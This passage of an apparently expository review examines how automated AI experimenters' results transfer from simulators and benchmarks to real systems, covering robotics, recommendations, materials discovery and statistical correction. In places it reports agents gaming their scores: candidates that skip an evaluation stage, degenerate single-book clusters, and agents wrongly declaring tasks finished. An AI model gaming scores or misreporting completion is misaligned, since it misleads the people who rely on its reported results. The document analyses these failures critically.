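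*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) explains the difference with Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of one part of a program to the speed of the whole. If f is the share of training time spent in the kernel, making the kernel run 1.23 times as fast saves (1 − 1/1.23)f, or about 0.19f, of training time. Setting this equal to the 1% reduction in training time gives an f of about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time would shorten training by only about 5%.

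Another part of the real system may already provide the improvement that a new design offers. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for one of Google's chips, and the designers confirmed that removing them was safe. But the software that turns circuit descriptions into hardware independently found the same saving. The finished chip would probably have had the improvement without AlphaEvolve, although finding it earlier may have helped the designers.

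*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to eleven problems in computer systems. One involved mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks spread across several processors. When some of these networks become busier than others, a program has to rearrange them to balance the work. The search found a program that does this in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6, with a similar balance. The benefit to users depends on how often a server has to rearrange its networks, which the program's running time doesn't show. If a server did this once a minute, the saving would be less than 0.03% of its time.

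### How accurate does the simulator need to be?

Cheng and colleagues argue that computer systems suit automated search because researchers can run each candidate and measure its performance. Each of their searches took at most 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the time people spent setting it up. They mostly used simulators, partly because these can be orders of magnitude faster than real systems.

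The simulators left out a lot. The one for mixture-of-experts models had 168 lines of code. Another scored ways of ordering database transactions as if every operation took the same time. In a real database, reading from disk takes much longer than reading from memory, so the best order in the simulator may not be the fastest in practice.

Cheng and colleagues say that the accuracy a simulator needs depends partly on which solutions the search might explore. For example, a network simulator that ignores the order in which data packets arrive may be adequate for methods that never change it. But an automated experimenter could propose a method that does, and the simulator would miss the resulting delays. A simulator that was reliable for human designs may therefore be unreliable for the designs an automated search finds.

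They also found overfitting to the simulated conditions. One task was to run jobs cheaply on spot instances, which are discounted cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. Their search found a policy that saved an average of 7% more than the best published one. To reduce overfitting, they used only 30% of the spot availability records in the search. When they limited a search to a single pattern of availability, it produced a policy that did worse on other patterns.

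In another problem, some candidates got high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation. Cheng and colleagues recommend using varied workloads, several measures of success and tests designed to expose cheating. They also suggest moving promising candidates from models that take little compute to more detailed simulators and finally to the real system.

Shen and colleagues' survey describes Primus, an agent that configures large training runs and chooses configurations by their predicted speed. When the predictions came from a simplified formula, the agent's best configuration had a projected gain of 2.3%, while an ordinary program that tried all 530 combinations found one with 8.6%. A predictor calibrated with measurements from real hardware raised the same agent's projected speed by 36%. Improving the predictor did more than improving the agent, since Primus's design added only 10% over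 a general coding agent with the same predictor.

In the survey's comparison of systems for managing AI workloads, the largest gains mostly come from simulators and offline tests. The program for mixture-of-experts models was about five times as fast as its predecessor, and Glia, which distributes users' requests among servers, cut the average completion time by a factor of 2.2. Most results on real computer clusters were improvements by factors of 1.02 to 1.79.

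Shen and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to overly optimistic simulators. For SchedMate, a cluster job scheduler, simulated results were within 3.7% of measurements on the physical machines. Glia's improvement was even larger on a real cluster with four processors, although the researchers used a different measure there. The studies also differ in workload, scale and the quality of the baseline. OptiCo, another agent for configuring training, improved on human experts' best configuration by less than 2%, but expert tuning leaves far less room for improvement than a simple default does.

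Among the systems for managing AI workloads that Shen and colleagues compare, only AlphaEvolve is reported to have been deployed in production. Another design has since come close to being deployed. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes a search for a better way to handle excess requests to a language model. The existing policy accepted every request until the servers were nearly overloaded, then rejected all low-priority requests. The policy found in simulation protects important requests by starting to reject some low-priority ones earlier, at random.

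The researchers compared the two policies on four real processors, using two kinds of workload, each at two levels of demand. The developers of llm-d, an open-source system for running language models, then added the new policy as an option, with the values from the simulation as its defaults. This shows they found the policy useful enough to include, but not how many operators use it or how well it works for them.

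### Book recommendations at Amazon

Karpathy's loop has also run for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations, but its effect on customers is still unknown. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report more than 220 experiments on two systems. They say neither system's measure of success has been validated against customer behavior. Pilots with live users are under way.

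One system describes each book by 128 numbers, chosen so that books that appeal to the same customers have similar numbers. To score it, the researchers took a book a customer had bought and checked whether the customer's next purchase was among the six most similar books. Recall@6 is the share of cases in which it was.

| Method | Recall@6 | Relative to the hand-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Method already in use | 2.82% | 0.74 |
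| Version hand-tuned over four engineer-weeks | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Agents' best version, average over 11 dates | 6.18% | 1.63 |
| Agents' best version, best date | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The paper's headline improvement, a factor of 1.82, comes from the best of the 11 dates. The 6.90% on that date is also the score recorded for the winning version during the search, so selection may have inflated it. The average over all the dates is a better estimate, and it still shows a large improvement. However, the factor of 1.63 comes from dividing this average by the same 3.79% for the hand-tuned version, so it doesn't show how that version would have done on the other dates.

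Recall@6 doesn't measure how customers respond to new recommendations. Customers made the recorded purchases while seeing Amazon's existing recommendations, which may have influenced what they bought. A suggested book counts as a success if the customer bought it, even if they would have found it without help. If the customer never came across the book, the suggestion counts as a failure, even if they would have loved it. Only a test with live customers can show whether the new recommendations change what people buy.

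The second system sorts books into groups and subgroups. Its main score measured how similar the books in each group were, giving half the weight to the broadest groups. An agent found it could raise this score by creating more and smaller groups. Many of the smallest groups held a single book, which made them useless for browsing. The agent could not change the evaluation code, so the higher score came from the design itself, not from tampering.

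The researchers added a limit on the number of levels and a measure of how usable the groups were, but none of the 15 runs met all three of their criteria. They concluded that the criteria conflict and that more tuning would not help, so one researcher designed a separate step to process the groups afterwards.

The agents also made an improvement that the score did not reward. The hand-tuned version could recommend only the 17% of books that customers had bought together with others. During an experiment on something else, an agent noticed this gap and added a way to place the remaining books using their text, which made 5.8 times as many books available to recommend. Chandran and colleagues note that wider coverage can lower Recall@6, so a loop that kept only changes that raised the score might have discarded this one.

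### From simulated robots to real ones

In 2024, Ma and co-authors introduced DrEureka, which used the language model GPT-4 to prepare robot policies for the real world. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 wrote reward functions, which are formulas that score a robot's behavior during training. Its instructions asked for safe behavior, such as smooth movement. The system trained a policy with each formula in a simulator and kept the best.
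2. The system then changed one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction, to find the range over which this policy still worked.
3. GPT-4 used those ranges to decide how much each property should vary in a final round of training with domain randomization.
4. The researchers tested the resulting policies on real robots.

With DrEureka's rewards and ranges, a four-legged robot moved 34% faster and 20% farther than with those designed by people. A robotic hand turned a cube nearly four times as often with the best DrEureka policy as with the human-designed one. However, the second step shows only which conditions the policy can handle in simulation, so it can't establish which ones the robot will meet.

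More recent systems run the search on real robots. In *ENPIRE*, three AI agents wrote programs to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in a simulator, but two failed when they repeated the search on real robots. *ENPIRE* attributes this to differences in friction, contact and movement between trials and between robots. The failures show that an agent's success at research in simulation may not carry over to physical experiments. They do not show that programs written in the simulator fail on real robots, because the agents searched separately in each setting.

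The researchers then encouraged the agents to combine different methods, including training neural networks, and reported success rates of 99% on several real tasks. A trial counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99%, because the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.56⁸, or about 1%. The researchers defend this measure by saying that it rewards a robot for recovering from its mistakes. Recovery is useful when a robot can safely try again, but the 99% doesn't show how often the first try succeeds.

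*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi et al., 2026) had agents write and improve programs for eight tasks directly on a two-armed robot. In seven of the tasks, the first success took between 1.5 hours (collecting blocks in a bowl) and 45 hours (pushing a T-shaped block). The average success rate was 91.1%, but this counts attempts with many versions of each program throughout development, so the final versions may be better. It also wasn't a held-out test, because the agents used the results to revise the programs.

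The final programs for those seven tasks run without a language model. The eighth task, plugging in a network cable, requires precise alignment, and after ten days the agents still had no program that could do it alone. The first success came about 15 hours later, with a language model helping during the task. A fixed program failed in all four recorded attempts, while the version that let a language model make decisions between steps succeeded in 10 of 17. If the fixed program had succeeded at the same rate, the chance of four straight failures would have been about 3%.

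An agent that searches on a real robot doesn't need a simulator, but it can still measure its results wrongly. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the vision software counted two touching rings as one and reported a correct move as a failure. After the agent fixed the software, the same image passed the check. In another task, the robot stacked blocks correctly, but the software measured large errors because it was using the wrong camera view. Changing the robot's movements would not have fixed either problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent must find out whether an apparent failure comes from the robot or from the measurement before it revises the program.

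Transfer can also depend on what the agent knows about the target. In a separate set of simulated tasks, Wang and colleagues first told the agents only to do well in unseen situations. They later specified the positions and orientations objects could have, and let the agents continue working. Average success rose in all five task categories, by 11 to 37 percentage points. In one task, stacking bowls, success rose from 0% to 86%. The extra work may explain part of the improvement, but an agent that doesn't know how the target varies can hardly test its program for those variations.

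*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) compares an automated evaluator's results with human assessments. A robot practiced eight real tasks while an AI model judged its attempts. People separately assessed 800 attempts at each stage, 20 per task in each of five training runs. By their count, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. The model's final estimate was close, at 70.4%, although it could still have been wrong about individual attempts. The system still needed human help, and its longest stretch without any in a typical six-hour run was 48 minutes.

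### Predicted materials and the A-Lab

Materials researchers can calculate whether a compound should be stable before anyone tries to make it. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested such predictions. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns and suggested new recipes when the first ones failed. Szymanski and co-authors originally reported in 2023 that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

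They also examined the 17 failures. In 11 cases, the main obstacle was that the reaction was too slow. Other causes included ingredients that evaporated, products that did not form crystals and errors in the calculations. A stability calculation compares a compound's energy with that of its alternatives, so it doesn't show whether the ingredients will react within a few hours in a furnace.

In 2024, Leeman and co-authors argued that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found serious errors in the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns and concluded that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than predicted.

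This disagreement concerns something the calculations left out. Suppose a compound contains two metals. The calculations gave each metal its own positions in the crystal, but in a real sample the two may be mixed at random over the same positions. Heat favors mixing. At temperature T, random mixing of two metals in equal amounts lowers the free energy per mixed position by

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,200 kelvin, a plausible furnace temperature, this is about 0.072 electronvolts. If a quarter of all the atoms are in mixed positions, the reduction is about 0.018 electronvolts per atom. The mixed form will be more stable at that temperature whenever the ordered arrangement saves less energy than this. A calculation that considers only ordered crystals can therefore predict a new compound where the furnace produces a known, disordered one.

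The X-ray patterns of the two forms can look very similar, so the software could mistake one for the other. Because it would be looking for the predicted ordered crystal, it could count the other form as a match and miss the same error the prediction had made. As with the robot's camera, running the experiment in the real world did not guarantee a reliable score.

Robots at the A-Lab did carry out the experiments, and many of the experiments produced crystals. But the critics reject the claims that these were new compounds and that they confirmed the predictions.

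In 2025, Zeni and co-authors described MatterGen, an AI model that proposes crystals with chosen properties. They asked it for a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the proposed compounds, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the goal. Here too, the two metals were partly mixed in the real sample. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data. If he is right, the measured stiffness is still useful evidence, but the compound is a much weaker test of whether the model can design new ones.

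### How unreported failures distort the record

Suppose teams test 100 designs from simulators in real systems and 40 of them work. If the teams publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will see 36 successes and 12 failures, an apparent success rate of 75% when the true rate is 40%. Publication multiplies the apparent odds of success by the ratio of the two publication rates, which is 4.5 in this example. Reading more published cases would not correct the error, because they would have been selected in the same way.

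The evidence from companies is especially hard to interpret because it may leave out failures. Google DeepMind's 2026 update is explicitly a collection of AlphaEvolve's most significant results. It lists gains in genetics, electricity grids, chip design and logistics, but not how many projects failed. The examples show that the method can produce useful designs in many fields, but we can't use them to estimate how likely the next project is to succeed.

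An agent that judges its own work can create the same bias within a single study. *RoboARCade* (2026) tested agents on 50 trials of simulated robot tasks. Initially, they solved 19, ran out of time or simulation steps in 19, and wrongly declared the task finished in 12. After one form of self-improvement, they solved more trials but were no better at noticing when they had failed. They solved 32, ran out of time or steps in 5, and wrongly declared the task finished in 13.

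If the agents also declared success in every trial they solved, their own reports would give 31 successes before the improvement and 45 afterwards, compared with true totals of 19 and 32. The reported gain of 14 would be close to the true gain of 13, but the final success rate would appear to be 90% instead of 64%.

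## Do explanations and research experience transfer, as well as designs?

A correct explanation can transfer to an environment where the design it explains would fail, but automated experimenters often don't find a correct one. General lessons about how to do research have had mixed effects on new tasks.

The learning rate discussed earlier shows why explanations should transfer better than designs. The rate that suited a narrow layer would be a bad setting for a wide one, but an experimenter that knew why it worked could calculate a suitable rate for the wider layer.

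*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) formalizes this argument. It proves that any agent whose regret stays low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximately correct causal model of how its data arise. The proof doesn't imply that an agent that scores well in the source environment has such a model. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that a causal model gives a large advantage in adaptation speed when the shift changes the cause, but not in every situation.

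### How ideas could save experiments

In *ExpEvolve*, Chen and colleagues treat ideas as the units of knowledge that an experimenter should keep. Formally, an idea z assigns each program p a yes-or-no value or a category, such as which starting layout it uses. A set of ideas describes a program by the list Z(p) = (z₁(p), …, z_r(p)). This description is faithful if the program's true performance depends only on the list:

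F(p; θ) = g(Z(p)) for some function g

Two programs with the same ideas then perform equally well, however differently someone wrote them.

Their Theorem 3.1 calculates how many trials such knowledge can save. There are K programs, and each trial adds noise with standard deviation σ. The experimenter wants a program within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose it can describe each program by d known features, and true performance is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Under some conditions on the features, this many trials are enough:

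8d (σ²/ε²) ln(2K/δ)

The experimenter tests d programs, each of which has only one of the features, and so estimates the d weights. It can then predict the performance of every other program without running it. If the programs are unrelated, a trial of one says nothing about the rest, and the experimenter needs at least

(K − 1) (σ²/8ε²) ln(1/2δ)

The first number grows roughly as d log K and the second as K.

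For example, suppose the performance of a million circle-packing programs depends only on which of five starting layouts and which of four refinement procedures each program uses. There are 20 combinations, so d is 20. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 2,800 trials are enough to find a program within 1 point of the best with 95% probability. If the million programs were unrelated, the experimenter would need at least 288,000 trials.

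The saving depends on d staying small. Twenty yes-or-no ideas can combine in 2²⁰ ways, just over a million. If every combination can have its own score, d is also over a million and the saving disappears. So the ideas must be few, or their effects must combine in a simple way, such as adding up.

The theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows the right features. In practice, the experimenter has to discover them, which requires testing programs in which the ideas vary separately. ExpEvolve asks a language model to compare programs whose scores differ in ways the current ideas can't explain, and to propose a new idea that explains the difference. On 11 mathematical tasks, the resulting ideas ranked 79% to 99% of program pairs correctly. These programs came from the same archive that ExpEvolve used to find the ideas, so this was not a held-out test.

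Theorem 3.1 concerns a single environment, but it would help with transfer if the same ideas determined performance in the target, even with different weights. The experimenter in the example could then find a good program with about 2,800 target trials instead of hundreds of thousands. However, a description can be faithful in the source but not in the target. For example, a rounding detail that makes no difference to a tolerant overlap check may determine whether the exact check accepts a program. The impossibility theorem implies that source trials alone may be unable to reveal this.

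### A program from one simulated world, tried in another

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, tested whether an explanation found in one environment helps in another. Their benchmark generates simulated systems, called worlds, such as two populations that compete through hidden resources. An agent runs experiments within a budget and writes a program that states which variables exist and how they interact. A separate procedure estimates the program's coefficients, so the agent only has to find the structure. In most worlds, the agent succeeds if its program predicts the results of hidden tests with an error below a tenth of the system's own variation. The tests include unfamiliar starting conditions, new interventions and much longer runs.

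To study transfer, Ji and colleagues built sets of three worlds:

- **The first world** contains some mechanism, meaning a particular piece of an equation.
- **The related world** contains the same mechanism, but it acts on different variables within different equations.
- **The control world** is the same as the related world except that another mechanism replaces the shared one.

After an agent had investigated the first world, fresh copies of it investigated the other two, with or without the program the original agent had written. These copies did not receive the program's fitted coefficients or the earlier data. Other copies received the true program of the first world. If the agent's program helped only in the related world, the benefit would come from the shared mechanism and not merely from seeing an example program.

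Nine language models each attempted four such problems, for a total of 36 studies. In one study, the agent submitted no program for the first world. The table adds up the results across models, with 95% confidence intervals for the related world.

| What the agent started with | Related world solved | Control world solved |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 (5–26%) | 1 of 35 |
| Its own program from the first world | 6 of 35 (8–33%) | 0 of 35 |
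| The true program of the first world | 10 of 36 (16–44%) | 2 of 36 |

The difference between 4 and 6 is too small to show that the agents' own programs helped. Claude Fable 5.1 solved two more related worlds with its program than without, Muse Spark 1.3 solved one more, and Kimi K3 solved one fewer. The other six models' totals didn't change. Even if those four outcomes were the only ones that changed, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur by chance in five cases out of eight.

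The gain was small partly because most of the programs were wrong. The agents solved the first world in only 6 of the 35 studies. In those six, they solved the related world five times with their program and twice without it. In the other 29, they solved it once with their program and twice without it. Agents given the true program solved the related world in 7 of the 30 studies in which the agent had not solved the first world.

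Ji and colleagues therefore compared all the agents that had a correct program, whether found or given, with all those that did not. Agents with a correct program solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts, and those without one in 5 of 64, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). In the control world the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. This is good evidence that a correct explanation can transfer, but it comes from only four shared mechanisms. One of the four accounts for 12 of the 20 successes in the related worlds, and two account for 18, so the results are a poor guide to how often other mechanisms would transfer. Even agents that had the true program of the first world failed in the related world in 26 of 36 attempts.

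The benchmark's main test, on 80 separate worlds, helps explain why agents find so few correct programs. In 55% of the failed investigations, the agent had collected enough data to fit the true program from random starting values, so it lacked the right structure. Agents tended to prefer programs that fit their data more closely. In an ecology world, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its program, which cut the error on the data it had collected by 76% but raised the error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126. Choosing an explanation by its score in the source environment can go wrong in the same way as choosing a design by that score. Ji and colleagues recommend testing a program under conditions where it could fail, rather than those where the agent fitted it.

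Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is correct either. Of the 230 programs that passed the hidden tests, 224 contained different terms from the true program. GPT 6 Astra solved the ecology world with a program that was wrong about which population depletes which resource. Such a program may work well enough in its own world but mislead an agent that reuses part of it in another.

### Explanations passed from one model to another

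An explanation can also transfer from one language model to another in the same environment. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents write their explanations as structural causal models, each made up of a diagram of what affects what, any hidden factors, and an equation for each variable. The system keeps several competing causal models and chooses the experiments on which their predictions differ most. It then revises the causal models whose predictions were wrong and discards any revision that contradicts earlier results.

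In one simulated world, for instance, the agent first proposed a force that falls in proportion to distance. This law overpredicted the force at intermediate distances, so the agent added a factor that weakens it there. A later revision corrected the errors at very short distances, and the resulting law matched the world's true one.

Zhao and colleagues then took causal models that several GPT models had developed and gave them to a weaker language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table shows Qwen's results on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with unusual physical laws.

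| Source of the causal models | Explanation score | Success in one try | Success within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 itself | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 35% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 40% | 64% |

The experiment shows that the weaker model could use explanations it had not produced, but it doesn't test whether those explanations hold in a new environment. The benchmark was the same, and a stronger model's causal model may already contain most of the answer.

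Replacing the causal models with free-text explanations lowered the explanation score of agents using GPT-5.5 from 75% to 48% and made their prediction error about 280 times as large. Choosing experiments at random was about as harmful. *Schema* (2026) also stores discovered mechanisms as executable programs, and its agent matched the median performance of the top 50 human players on a maze benchmark.

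All of EvoSCM's tests took place in simulation. Zhao and colleagues note that in real research, observations are noisy, experiments are expensive and nobody has the true answer to compare with.

### Lessons with conditions attached

An experimenter can also learn which methods work in which circumstances. *LegoSR* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for the equation behind a set of data. The agent can use seven existing search methods and keeps an Experience Library of lessons from earlier searches.

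The lessons are about methods rather than equations. Each links a measurable condition of the data to a choice of method and settings, and records how often that choice worked. For example, one lesson covers noisy data on a one-dimensional grid where estimates of the derivatives have large errors. It records that a genetic search using derivatives from a neural network found the right structure in 65% of earlier runs under those conditions. Before starting a new search, the agent measures the conditions of the data and retrieves the lessons that match.

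Mao and colleagues tested the library on 25 partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat change over space and time. For each equation, the agent could use only lessons from other families of equations. The table shows how many of 75 runs found the right equation at each noise level.

| Noise in the data | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68 | 71 |
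| 1% | 50 | 57 |
| 5% | 43 | 55 |

Most of the benefit came from hard cases, which none of the seven methods could solve with its default or recommended settings. In these cases, the library raised successes from 49 to 69 out of 105. Across matched runs, it turned 26 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. The searches also became faster, with the median time at 5% noise falling from 23 to 12 minutes.

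This is the clearest evidence here that research experience can transfer, although the new problems had the same type and the same kind of artificial noise as the old ones. Written guidance about the methods and the search process helped more than the library did, adding 41 successes compared with the library's 22. The library also grows through comparisons of the agent's answers with known equations, so it could not grow in this way from a problem whose answer nobody knows.

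### When a research habit helps and when it hurts

Broader experience has transferred less reliably. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four agent systems practice on tasks from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and the earth and space sciences. Depending on the system, practice could change the agent's memories, its prompts and tools, or its procedure for improving itself, but not the weights of the underlying language model. They then froze each system and compared it with its original version on 20 new tasks that required building a predictive model.

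In one experiment the systems practiced on similar modeling tasks, and in another on smaller data analysis tasks, such as working out how uncertain a set of measurements is. The table shows the average percentage change in their scores on the new modeling tasks.

| System | After practice on data analysis | After practice on modeling |
|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | +1.13% | +1.42% |
| HyperAgents | +0.55% | −1.64% |
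| InternAgent-1.5 | −0.13% | +1.05% |
| SIA-H | −2.74% | −3.34% |

Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs. After practice on data analysis, EvoScientist's average score rose from 0.5053 to 0.5090 (0.5 matches a reference solution and 1 is perfect), a rise of about half its standard error. Including further experiments in which the systems practiced on a single science, half of the 24 practiced versions did worse on average than the originals, and all 24 did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. But all five agents that Qin and colleagues tested found stronger solutions sooner when they kept their experience, so the benefit may depend on the agents and tasks.

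Xu and colleagues traced some of the changes to particular rules. EvoScientist learned from data analysis to write a separate program that recalculates its results before submission. It did this in 38 of 60 test runs, up from 2 of 60 before practice. On a task about cracks growing in metal, the check revealed a bug that had made the predictions constant within each specimen. After fixing the bug, the agent scored higher than in any of its three original runs. The agent also checked its work on a task about reconstructing infrared spectra, but all three runs scored lower than the originals. The agent could use the check to confirm that its program did what it intended, but not that it had chosen a good model.

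Another rule did harm when circumstances changed. During practice, HyperAgents had found that validation scores overstated the accuracy of its chosen models. To prevent overfitting, it adopted the rule of submitting the simplest model whenever several were nearly tied. One new task was to use the weather to predict the flow of carbon dioxide at half-hour intervals in a withheld year. With only three years of training data, the validation scores were so uncertain that a simple historical average counted as tied with the best model. Two runs submitted that average, which ignores the weather, even though the weather was the most useful information. A third blended the average with a model that used the weather. All three did worse than the original agent.

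A third rule transferred from one science to another. Practice on chemistry tasks taught EvoScientist to validate its models the way the final test would score them. Its chemistry score didn't change, but its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541. The gain came from two tasks that required predictions beyond the observed range. The agent now validated most of its models on predictions of this kind, which helped it choose better ones.

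The researchers selected these cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate how transfer can work but not how often it does. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents should store the conditions under which a lesson is useful. LegoSR does this, but its conditions, such as the noise level, are easy to measure in advance. It is much harder to know before starting a task whether a bug or a poor choice of model will limit the score.

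### Training the skill into a model

Research experience can also be used to train a language model. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated 555 small machine learning research tasks and recorded how GPT-5 worked on them, including its failed experiments and debugging. They then trained smaller models to imitate about 17,000 of the better records and tested these models on other research benchmarks.

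| Model size (parameters) | MLGym, before → after | MLAgentBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 → 0.963 | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 → 0.973 | 0.044 → 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 → 0.984 | 0.126 → 0.420 |

These are averages over three runs. The MLAgentBench results varied widely. The trained 8-billion-parameter model's standard deviation was 0.212, about as large as its average score. The trained models also did better on a task like Karpathy's loop, where their first proposed settings improved a small language model's loss by 5% over the baseline.

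Overlap between the training and test tasks probably doesn't explain the gains. Cai and colleagues found no eight-word sequence that appeared in both the training tasks and the tasks from MLGym or MLAgentBench, and only 6 of the 555 training tasks were even moderately similar to a test task. The training did use MLGym's format for interacting with the computer. Familiarity with that format may have helped on MLGym, but it is less likely to explain the gains on the other two benchmarks.

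The trained models may have learned to work more competently without learning to choose better experiments. Before training, they often failed because they kept repeating edits that didn't work. Afterwards, their most common failure was submitting an answer in the wrong format. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained by imitation learns to carry out and refine experiments but is not directly trained to explore or to find new ideas.

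GPT-5 was also far more capable than the models that learned from it, so the main results don't show whether a model can improve by learning from the experience of one closer to its own level. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-5's records with those of Qwen3-32B, the average MLGym gains were about 3%, far smaller than the variation between runs. In one of the three runs, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse after training than before.

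## How can transfer be tested and improved on a limited budget?

A few tests in the target environment can settle questions that no number of source trials can. When target tests are expensive, an experimenter can vary the source environment, use a few target runs to correct many source scores, split the budget between cheap and expensive tests, or search for the cases where a candidate does worst. Each method assumes something about how the source and target are related.

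### Scoring candidates in several source environments

Searching on a single benchmark can produce a narrow fix, like the prompt-injection defense that helped only on the benchmark where agents had tuned it. An experimenter with several source environments must combine their scores into one number, and the choice of formula can change which candidate ranks first. In the invented example below, each score is the percentage of the gap to a perfect result that a candidate closes.

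| Candidate | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 20 | **65.0** | 53.4 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 35 | 60.0 | **56.7** | 35 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 42 | 45.7 | 45.5 | **42** |

A has the highest arithmetic mean, B the highest geometric mean and C the highest minimum. With the arithmetic mean, 15 points gained in one environment make up for 15 lost in another, which is reasonable if the target draws its cases equally from all three. The geometric mean weighs proportional changes, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. The minimum suits a target that mixes the three environments in unknown proportions. C would close at least 42% of the gap in any such mixture, while A might close only 20%. But if the proportions turned out to be equal, C would score 19 points lower than A.

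The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If a candidate is equally good in all three environments and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, its lowest score will be about 4.2 points too low on average. A candidate that is clearly weak in one environment has almost no such bias, so noise puts the consistent candidates that this rule should favor at a disadvantage. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) set out to evolve packing and scheduling rules with the best worst-case performance, but they ranked the rules by mean score because single outliers can dominate the minimum and make selection unstable.

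Testing every candidate in three environments that cost the same to run triples the cost of a search. The method fails when the target has a feature that all the sources lack. If all three contain only short tasks, no scoring rule can favor candidates that handle long ones. The arithmetic mean and the minimum also require scores on comparable scales. If scores vary by 50 points in one environment and 5 in another, the first will largely determine the ranking by arithmetic mean. Multiplying all the scores in one environment by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean, but the geometric mean requires positive scores.

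### Correcting source scores with a few target runs

Suppose researchers want to know a robot policy's average score in the real world. They can run it thousands of times in a simulator but only 20 times on the robot. Let F be its score on a case in the simulator, such as one starting position, and Y its score on the same case in reality. The average real score is

E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F]

The researchers can estimate the first term from N simulated runs, and the second from n cases they run in both environments:

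estimate = (average of N source scores) + (average of n target-minus-source differences)

The second term removes the simulator's average error, however large it is. When F is a model's prediction, this method is called prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that survey statisticians already had the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. The method uses F as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps cancel noise in another.

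If the two sets of runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

With unlimited source runs, the first term vanishes. If F and Y each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, then Var(Y − F) = 2 − 2ρ. At a correlation of 0.8 this is 0.4, so 20 pairs give a variance of 0.4/20 = 0.02. The 20 target scores alone would give 1/20 = 0.05, and matching 0.02 would take 50 target runs. At a correlation of 0.5, Var(Y − F) is 1 and the correction gains nothing, while at lower correlations it increases the variance of the estimate.

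A weighted version, introduced in *PPI++* (2023), avoids most of that loss. It starts from the average of the n target scores and adds a weighted adjustment:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(F̄_N − F̄_n)

F̄_N is the average of all the separate source runs, and F̄_n is the source average on the paired cases. If the paired cases happened to be easy, F̄_n will be above F̄_N and the adjustment will lower the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the source, and setting it to 1 gives the unweighted version. With unlimited source runs and unit variances, the estimate's variance is (1 − 2λρ + λ²)/n. It is lowest at λ = ρ, where it equals (1 − ρ²)/n.

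In practice, researchers have to estimate λ, usually from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that when λ is estimated this way and scores follow a bell curve, the weighted version beats the target scores alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.24 for 20 pairs. The table shows the variance for 20 pairs and unlimited source runs. The last column uses the version they analyze, which estimates λ by dividing the covariance in the pairs by the known variance of the source scores.

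| Correlation | Target scores only | Unweighted | Best λ known | λ estimated from the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

At a correlation of 0.8, estimating λ does slightly worse than setting it to 1. Using the same pairs twice can also make the estimate look more precise than it is. To correct this, Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which means estimating λ on one half of the pairs, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. With cross-fitting, the correlation must exceed about 0.35 because each half has only ten pairs.

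The method fails if the paired cases aren't a random sample of the cases that matter. If engineers try only safe starting positions on the real robot, the correction may be wrong for other positions. The large set of source runs should also be new. If it consists of the runs used to select the candidate, luck will have inflated F̄_N but not the source scores on new paired cases, and the estimate will be too high. Each finalist also needs its own pairs, because a candidate that exploits a fault in the simulator has a much larger error than one that doesn't.

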